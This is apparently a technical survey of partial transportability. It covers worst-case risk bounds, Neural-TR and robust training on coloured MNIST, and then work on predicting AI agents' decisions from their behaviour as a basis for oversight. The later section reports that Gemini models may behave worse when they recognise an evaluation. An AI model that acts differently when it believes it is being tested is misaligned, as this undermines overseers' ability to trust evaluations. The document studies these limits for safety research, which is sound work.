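| Always 1 | 0.0425 | 0 | 1 | Right |

The risk is 0.9575, the highest possible for any compatible target. The data from source 1 imply that at least 0.1825 of the population would have $Y = 1$ if $X$ were 0. At most 0.14 of the target population can have $X = 1$, so at least 0.0425 has $X = 0$ and $Y = 1$, and the predictor "not $X$" is correct for that share.

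If the target combined the two mechanisms as the equations give them, the predictor would err in only 9.5% of cases. The source data are consistent with both that target and the one in the table. No other fixed rule has a lower worst-case risk. Always guessing 1 has the same worst-case risk, and the two remaining rules, "$X$" and "always 0", can be wrong every time. Guessing by coin flip has an expected error rate of 0.5 whatever the target.

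### Neural causal models and Neural-TR

The number of response types grows rapidly with the number of variables, and the authors describe the canonical method in their slides as intractable in practice. They therefore use neural causal models, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each variable gets a neural network whose inputs are the variable's observed causes and random noise, and confounded variables share a noise input. If two environments share the mechanism for a variable, they use the same network weights for it. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to make the target risk as high as possible while still fitting the source data. The authors prove in their second theorem that this also gives a tight bound, in the limit of unlimited data and with sufficiently flexible networks.

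Neural-TR (neural transportability) reduces computation by searching only over the parts of the model that the source data leave undetermined. It drops variables that affect neither the label nor the predictor's inputs, and groups the rest into clusters of variables linked by unobserved confounders, as in the 2012 transportability algorithm. If a source has no selection node pointing into a cluster, a model of that cluster trained on the source also applies in the target, so its weights stay fixed. One of the paper's examples has nine inputs and a label. Data from source 1 train the model for one cluster of four variables, and data from source 2 train the model for the label and one input. Only the remaining four variables need an adversarial search.

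In practice, Neural-TR maximises the target risk plus a multiple $\Lambda$ of the fit to the source data. If $\Lambda$ is too small, the optimiser can sacrifice fit for risk and return a ceiling that is too high. If the optimiser gets stuck before the maximum, the ceiling is too low, which is worse in a safety guarantee. For three predictors in the small examples, the exact answer is available for comparison:

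| Predictor | Exact worst-case risk | Reported by the paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Not $X$" in the bow example | 0.9575 | 0.18 |
| $Z$ in the ten-cause example | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $\text{parity}(C) \oplus W$ in the ten-cause example | 1 | about 0.90 |

The exact values are calculations from the paper's equations. The paper requires every combination of values to have nonzero probability, so compatible targets can get arbitrarily close to these values but can't reach them. For $Z$, the worst target has even parity and a $W$ that is always the opposite of $Y$. The diagram permits this because both $W$ and the causes have selection nodes. The slides give 0.1 as the upper limit for $Z$.

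All three reported figures are too low, which would be expected if the search stopped before reaching the maximum. For the bow example, an additional constraint that the paper doesn't state could also explain the gap. Jalaldoust and colleagues report matching ceilings from a second method, which draws canonical models at random by Gibbs sampling. This is weak support, because random draws rarely produce the extreme pairing in the table above, and the highest of 10,000 draws can be far below the true maximum. The theorems are unaffected, but a ceiling from Neural-TR is guaranteed only if the search has found the maximum.

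### Training against the worst case

Causal Robust Optimization (CRO) uses Neural-TR to find a better predictor. It starts from any predictor, finds the compatible environment where that predictor does worst, and adds data from this environment to a collection. It then retrains the predictor to minimise its highest risk over the collection, and repeats. It stops when the predictor's risk in the newest worst environment exceeds its highest risk over the collection by no more than a small tolerance $\delta$.

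When CRO stops, its predictor's worst-case risk is at most $\delta$ above its highest risk in the collection. CRO chose this predictor to minimize that highest risk, so the best possible predictor's highest risk in the collection is at least as large. Since every environment in the collection is compatible, the best predictor's highest risk there can't exceed its own worst-case risk. The worst-case risk of CRO's predictor is therefore at most $\delta$ above the lowest possible.

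This argument holds only if Neural-TR finds the true worst environment every time. When it doesn't, CRO may stop too early. In the ten-cause example, CRO chose $Z$, which is the best fixed rule, but it guarantees an error of at most 10%, not 5%. In the bow example, CRO chose "not $X$" and reported a worst-case risk of 0.18, although under the printed equations no fixed rule guarantees anything useful.

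The largest experiment uses coloured MNIST, a standard test of whether image classifiers rely on misleading cues. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least five. The digits are red or green, and colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one source and 80% in the other. In the target, the mechanism that assigns colours may be anything. Jalaldoust and colleagues compared CRO with three ways of training:

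| Training method | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled sources | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| CRO | about 0.25 |

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the highest risk among several groups of data, here the two sources. This protects against any mixture of the sources, but colour usually agrees with the label in both sources and therefore in every mixture of them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a representation of the images such that one classifier built on it is optimal in every source. Colour can pass this test even though its reliability varies, because the condition constrains only which label is more probable, not how probable it is, and a colour that agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time favours the same label in both sources. The exact problem is also hard to solve, so in practice IRM uses an approximate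 penalty.

The worst case is easy to work out here because only the colour mechanism can change. In the worst target, every image has whichever colour makes the classifier err more on that image's label. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of images whose colour agrees with the label and on 95% of the others. Its risk is 14% in the first source and 23% in the second, but 95% in a target where colour and label always disagree. A classifier that ignores colour has the same risk in every target. That risk is about 25%, because a quarter of the images in the standard dataset have wrong labels.

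CRO reached this solution in three rounds. The first worst environment paired green almost perfectly with the label 1, so the retrained classifier relied on colour. The next environment paired red with the label 1, which pushed that classifier's risk close to 1. After training on both environments, the classifier used the shape of the digit, because colour no longer helped predict the label.

The comparison favours CRO, as Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge, because CRO uses a selection diagram that marks colour as unreliable, and the other methods cannot use this information. A fairer test would give group DRO the colour of each image and treat the four combinations of label and colour as its groups. Its training objective would then also strongly favour ignoring colour. Another reason the baselines' risks are higher than in published benchmarks is that a benchmark tests a classifier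 in one held-out environment, whereas Neural-TR searches for the worst one.

### The need for a diagram

The guarantee for coloured MNIST assumes that handwriting, labelling and the frequency of each label stay the same. If people in the target environment write their sevens differently, a ceiling of 0.25 no longer holds. For real photographs or text, it is much harder to identify the causal variables, let alone which of their mechanisms may change.

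Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies only to a narrow class of problems because it requires a diagram. Representation learning, in which a network finds useful features of images or text by itself, applies much more widely, but it is hard to tell when those features will remain reliable in a new environment. They present partial transportability as a complement to it for cases where structural knowledge exists. They suggest that later work could use partially known diagrams, or assume linear mechanisms to handle more variables.

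Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's earlier paper does not require the diagram. If a representation has the same relation to the label in every source, they treat this as evidence that the relation will hold in the target, and they prove when this inference is justified. Without the diagram, they need additional assumptions about how representative the sources are of the possible targets. The coloured digits show why such assumptions matter, because a colour can be associated with the same label in two sources and with the opposite label in a target.

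A selection diagram also has no way to express how large a change may be. A mechanism is either the same or completely unrestricted, which is partly why the worst cases above are so bad. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, developed a related worst-case risk at the same time, for a linear model in which the user sets a limit on the size of the shift. With a single input, the model is

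$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^* X + \xi.$$

Only the distribution of $A$ changes between environments. Hidden confounding makes the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ correlated. If the mean of $A^2$ in the target is at most $M$, the best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X$ is

$$\beta = \beta^* + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\eta, \xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta) + M}.$$

If $\beta^* = 1$, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, the best coefficient with no shift is 1.5, which makes full use of the confounded correlation. It falls to 1.25 for $M = 1$ and to 1.05 for $M = 9$, close to the causal effect of 1. Relying on the correlation is therefore justified when the shift is small, but doing so under a large shift would risk large errors.

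With many inputs, the source data may not determine $\beta^*$ in every direction, so Kostin and colleagues also take the worst case over the values of $\beta^*$ that fit the data. On gene-expression data, existing robust methods fell further behind the best achievable error as more of the test data came from unseen environments, and their method generalised better. Their optimality proof covers only the linear model, which assumes no change in the mechanism of $Y$ or in the hidden confounders.

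### Later work, 2025 to 2026

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, let the learner see a few labelled examples from the target. In their opening example, the inputs are digits, and the label is $X_1 - X_2$ in the source and $X_3 - X_2$ in the target, with noise added and the result taken modulo 10 in both. No set of inputs has the same relation to the label in both environments, and existing transportability results don't apply because the label has different causes. But the label is based on subtracting one digit from another in both environments, so a learner can train a subtraction module on the source and connect it to different inputs in the target.

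Their method builds candidate predictors by combining such modules and uses the target examples to choose among them, without needing a diagram. The number of target examples it needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps in the combination. But the theory assumes no unobserved confounders, which the 2024 bounds allow.

Others have applied partial transportability to actions. In the appendix to their work on bandits, Park and Lee give an algorithm that returns formulas for lower and upper bounds on an action's effect in the target. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) discusses such bounds and cases where combining several sources makes them unnecessary. In one of its examples, observations from one source and experiments from another determine an action's effect in the target, even though the experiments manipulate a variable that nobody can control there.

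## Predicting AI agents outside their training environment, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can use the results described so far to work out what to expect from a treatment or a predictor in a new environment. Since 2025, Bellot has also studied what to expect from an AI agent in a new environment. On his website, he describes his goal as improving decision-making with data and guaranteeing the safety and alignment of AI algorithms. In July 2025, he gave an invited workshop talk titled *From Causal Models to AI Safety Guarantees*.

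He had set out his reasons that April in *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. It lists twelve arguments, several of which rely on transportability. If environments differ because their mechanisms differ, whether a system will keep working in a new environment depends on which mechanisms change. Jalaldoust and colleagues had already used this idea to derive worst-case guarantees for predictors, and the post suggests similar guarantees for policies, which could help people monitor AI systems. It also suggests bounding an agent's choices when its environment changes, so that an overseer could rule out some actions in advance.

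Another argument concerns proxy goals. Developers usually train an agent on something measurable that correlates with what they want, and the correlation may break in a new environment. Knowing which mechanisms stay the same might show how the correlation will change.

At the time, a theorem supported only the guarantees for predictors. Jung and Bellot had estimated the value of policies across environments, but only where the experiments determine that value. The post presents the ideas about agents' choices and proxy goals as possibilities. It received a score of 11 and little response. One commenter did not examine the individual arguments, but strongly agreed that discussions of AI underrate causality, and doubted that engineers had absorbed the point that any guarantee of generalisation needs assumptions about how training and test environments are related.

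### The agent's world model as the unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) turned the proposal about agents' choices into a set of theorems in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. The unknown is now the agent's own model of the world, which they represent as an SCM, rather than the target environment, as in the earlier papers. They define a belief as any probability that follows from this model. They claim only that the agent behaves as if it had such a model, not that it literally contains one. One reason to expect this is a theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, that an agent with low regret under many shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

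The agent chooses the decision $d$ with the highest expected utility $Y$ under its model, where $Y$ is between 0 and 1. The agent is grounded if, for every decision, its model gives the same probabilities as the real training environment. Grounding doesn't determine what the agent believes about an environment where some mechanism has changed. The agent is weakly predictable under a shift if an observer can rule out at least one decision because it is suboptimal in every model the agent could have. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

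The first theorem covers a shift that fixes a variable $Z$ at the value $z$. When the agent sees no further context before deciding, its expected utility for decision $d$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathbb{E}}[Y \mid do(z), d] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]\,P_d(z) + 1 - P_d(z),$$

where the hat marks the agent's belief and the subscript $d$ marks quantities from the training environment under that decision. This is the bow interval again, since grounding settles the agent's beliefs only for cases where $Z$ already equals $z$.

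An observer can rule out a decision exactly when its upper limit is below another decision's lower limit. If no two intervals are separated this way, every decision is optimal under some model that fits all the training data. For strong predictability, one decision's lower limit must exceed the upper limits of all the others. The paper's remark on this case reverses the roles, so with three or more decisions its condition would identify the worst decision instead of the best.

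### The medical AI

In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and $Y = 1$ means success. Blood pressure $Z$ is high ($Z=1$) in 40% of the training population. Among these patients, treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The system will now treat patients who take a second drug that holds $Z$ at 1.

Two of the five equally common types of patient already have high blood pressure. The system's choice depends on what it has learned about the other three. In one model that fits the data, high blood pressure would make treatment 1 succeed for two of those three types and treatment 0 for none, so the overall success rates are 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 0. In another, high blood pressure would make treatment 0 succeed for all three types and treatment 1 for none, so the rates are 0.4 for treatment 1 and 0.8 for treatment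 0. The observer can't tell from the training data which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The intervals below include a variation not in the paper, in which 90% of the training population has high blood pressure and success rates among those patients stay the same.

| | 40% had high blood pressure | 90% had high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
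| Treatment 0 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

In the first column the intervals overlap, so neither treatment can be ruled out. In the second, treatment 1 is better under every model the system could have, and since there are only two treatments, the system is strongly predictable.

The switch happens when two thirds of the training population has high blood pressure. In general, suppose that the decisions don't affect $Z$, and that when $Z = z$ the better decision has average utility $a$ and the worse one $b$. The intervals separate when

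$$P(z) > \frac{1}{1 + a - b}.$$

Since $a - b$ is at most 1, $P(z)$ must be more than one half. So without further assumptions, the theorem can rule out a decision only when the shift fixes a variable at a value it had in most training cases. For a value that never occurred in training, both intervals run from 0 to 1.

The theorem also implies that any decision the observer can rule out is worse in the new environment, as measured by $Y$, because the real environment is one of the models that fit the training data. But the observer cannot rule out a dangerous decision this way if it scores well on $Y$.

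Predictions for particular kinds of patient can be much weaker than predictions for the average patient. Suppose the system also sees a symptom, 10% of the training population has both the symptom and high blood pressure, and the other numbers are those in the second column. For patients with the symptom, the theorem gives 0.5 to 1 for treatment 1 and 0.25 to 0.75 for treatment 0, so the intervals overlap again. They overlap because the second drug might cause the symptom in some patients, and nothing is known about how those patients would respond. Knowing that blood pressure does not affect the symptom would remove this doubt, but that knowledge would have to come from a causal diagram.

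### Other shifts and several environments

People often don't know exactly how an environment will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that the mechanism of some variable will be different, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the training data. The agent might believe that the new mechanism will switch each patient's blood pressure to the other of its two possible values. The training data don't include how those patients respond at that other value, so the agent's model could predict that one treatment will always succeed and the other always fail, or the reverse.

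Some information about the new environment helps. Suppose the agent moves from a young population, where 40% have high blood pressure, to an older one, where it knows that 90% do. Treatment 1 succeeded in all of the original 40%. Only 10% of the new population lacks high blood pressure, so at least 30% of the population has it and would benefit from treatment 1. That is a third of those with high blood pressure, so the success rate among them lies between 0.33 and 1. The same reasoning gives 0.11 to 0.89 for treatment 0, so neither treatment can be excluded.

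The paper measures this uncertainty with the preference gap, which is the agent's expected utility for one decision minus that for another. The minimum gap it reports in favour of treatment 1 is about −0.55, which is consistent with these intervals. The minimum in favour of treatment 0 is −1, but it could be −0.89, because a success rate can't exceed 1. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is not tight. The formula in the main text has a sign error, but the appendix has the version that produces their numbers.

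Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the intervals. Suppose a shift will fix two variables at 1, and each independently equals 1 in 80% of training cases. Both equal 1 in only 64% of cases, but with the success rates above, the observer needs two thirds to exclude the worse decision. If the agent is also grounded in an environment where the first variable is already fixed at 1, the relevant share is 80%, and the observer can exclude that decision.

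The theorem for several environments uses the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit that any single environment provides. The paper proves that this is optimal for two environments, but tighter limits are possible with three. Suppose two variables each equal 1 half the time, independently, and a decision succeeds in every observed case where both equal 1. An experiment that fixes one of the variables guarantees success in half of all cases, so the theorem's lower limit is 0.5. But the two experiments, one for each variable, cover partly different cases, and combined with data from the original environment they guarantee success in 75% of cases.

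### Beliefs about fairness and harm

In their introduction, Bellot and colleagues say that an AI's beliefs about the fairness and harm of its decisions provably can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. Their theorems support this for one definition of fairness, but show that behaviour limits what the AI's beliefs about harm could be.

Fairness is defined counterfactually, by how a decision would have turned out for the same people had they belonged to another group, such as another sex. The fairness gap is the expected utility in that imagined case minus the actual expected utility. If the actual expected utility is 0.7, the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. This interval always includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the agent believes its decision to be unfair. The interval also always has width 1, so behaviour can't show that the agent believes the decision to be nearly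 fair. Behaviour does constrain the agent's beliefs about direct discrimination, a different definition that compares what happens when an intervention sets the group and holds everything else fixed.

Harm is the share of people for whom a baseline decision would have succeeded and the chosen one fails. If the chosen decision has success rate $s$ and the baseline has success rate $b$, the agent's belief about this share lies between

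$$\max\{0,\, b - s\} \quad \text{and} \quad \min\{b,\, 1 - s\}.$$

In the medical example, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% of the original population and treatment 0 for 40%, so the agent must believe that choosing treatment 0 over treatment 1 harms between 20% and 60% of patients. The paper's printed formula has $s$ where it should have $1-s$. As printed, the formula would imply that a decision that always succeeds harms at least half of people whenever the baseline succeeds half the time.

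### Imperfect agents

Bellot and colleagues also consider approximately grounded agents, whose beliefs about the training environment may be somewhat wrong. In the original medical example, they let each treatment's believed probabilities differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so the believed probability of any event can be off by at most 0.1. By drawing random distributions within this limit, they estimate minimum preference gaps of −0.55 and −0.88, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 for a grounded agent. The exact minimums are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9, because random draws tend to miss the extremes. In the version where 90% have high blood pressure, the smallest gap in favour of treatment 1 falls from 0.35 to 0.15 but stays positive, so the observer can still exclude treatment 0.

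An agent may also fail to choose the best decision when another is almost as good. If it reliably detects only differences above $\lambda$, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than $\lambda$ in every possible model.

Proxy goals make an agent's decisions harder to predict. Suppose the agent pursues its own idea of health, $Y^*$, and the observer knows that $Y^* = 1$ in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is $Y = 1$. The paper's minimum gaps are then −0.64 and −0.82. They come from the formula $0.9\,P_d(z, Y=1) - 1$, which is negative for any data, so this assumption alone can never exclude a decision. The assumption doesn't limit how often the agent counts a measured failure as a success. If the observer also knew that this happens in at most 10% of failures, then in the version with 90% high blood pressure, treatment 1 would be worth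 at least 0.81 to the agent and treatment 0 at most 0.595, so treatment 0 could again be excluded.

An observer who knows neither an agent's goals nor its beliefs is even worse off, because many combinations of the two can explain the same actions. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about language models.

Knowing the causal structure helps the observer most in predicting the agent. If the observer knew that the agent's model has no unobserved confounder between blood pressure and the outcome, the expected success rates under the shift would be exactly 1 and 0.5, and the agent would be strongly predictable even in the original example.

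### How well present agents fit

Bellot and colleagues state on their conference poster that the bounds need no assumption beyond the agent's competence. In practice, that assumption includes several demanding conditions, which language-model agents only partly meet.

One condition is that the data cover every decision, because the theorem uses the outcome of each decision in training. The agent's own choices do not appear in the formula. In the medical example, a trained agent would always choose treatment 1, because it succeeds more often overall. Someone who saw only those choices would learn nothing about treatment 0, so its upper limit would be 1. Bellot and colleagues therefore assume that every combination of values occurs with positive probability, which they consider reasonable if the agent explores before settling on a policy. An observer could also run a randomised trial of the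 treatments without the agent, because grounding links the results to the agent's beliefs.

Grounding depends on exploration. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains how a model that learns from a narrow policy can end up ignoring actions. If doctors always gave treatment 1 to patients with high blood pressure, a model could predict these patients' outcomes perfectly without learning what the treatment does. The same problem can affect language models trained to predict the results of actions. *From Word to World* (2025) found that training only on expert behaviour was not enough when other agents behaved differently, and that more varied data helped.

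Exploration during training also seems to help the agents themselves. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent trained to explore did household tasks in a text simulation. Its success rate barely changed in new scenes, while an agent trained with another method, GiGPO, did noticeably worse in them. The gap between the two roughly doubled, to about 12 percentage points. This fits the idea that exploration improves grounding, but the experiment did not measure the agents' beliefs.

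Grounding may also hold only in parts of an environment. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps. A medical agent might predict the effects of common treatments well but those of rare treatments poorly, so a single error limit for all decisions would be too strict for some and too loose for others.

Other work has more directly tested the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a text-based grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activations, and used its choices to estimate the value it placed on each position. They calculated how much expected value each action lost compared with the best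 action under those beliefs. A perfect maximiser's loss would be zero. The model's average loss was 0.467 when it had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the estimated values predicted only 45% of the agent's actions in new positions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Some of the measured loss may therefore come from errors in the estimates. In three individual cases, which are easier to interpret, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the wall was there. Okcu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often this happens. They do support a caution in the 2025 paper, which leaves agents' statements about their future actions out of its analysis because a system's statements may not match its actions.

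Errors can also be systematic. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the same model in similar grids. When it needed a key to reach the goal, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, 97% of its moves were optimal, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. A large enough $\lambda$ could allow for such small detours, but it would not predict their direction, and it would leave the observer able to rule out fewer decisions.

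Experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, including that the agent makes the choices that maximise its utility. Arghal and colleagues think language-model agents are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. In their tests, the share of optimal moves fell as grids became larger and had more walls. The assumption of optimal choice therefore seems to fit best when a task is well within an agent's abilities. Stronger models may come closer to optimal choice on these grids, but they are also given harder tasks.

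Agents that recognise tests pose a different problem. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reports in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) that its Gemini models may behave worse when they are aware of an evaluation, in this case because they took it as a test of strategic ability. Let $Z$ record whether the agent believes it is being tested. If all the data come from tests that the agent recognises, the data never include the value $Z$ takes in real use, and the theorem cannot exclude any decision.

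### Work since the 2025 paper

DeepMind's July 2026 summary has a section on "Causal Alignment", which aims to explore the limits of what experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. This is close to the question of the 2025 paper, but the section does not mention it. The section's main theoretical result is from *General agents contain world models* (2025), which showed that an observer can recover a world model from the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent without strong assumptions about its rationality. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends this result to agents that choose at random and see only part of their environment.

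These results use different evidence from the bounds of Bellot and colleagues. The bounds concern an agent with one utility function in one or a few environments, so many world models remain possible. An observer who can give an agent many goals learns more, because different goals test different parts of its model. But this works only for goals the agent can pursue competently. *World Models in Pieces* proves that when the agent can't, a wrong model of the environment can also explain its behaviour.

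Shah and Farquhar write that the team also develops ways to measure goal-directedness in language models and hopes to combine both lines of work into a theory of "behavioural interpretability" with practical tools for AI agents.
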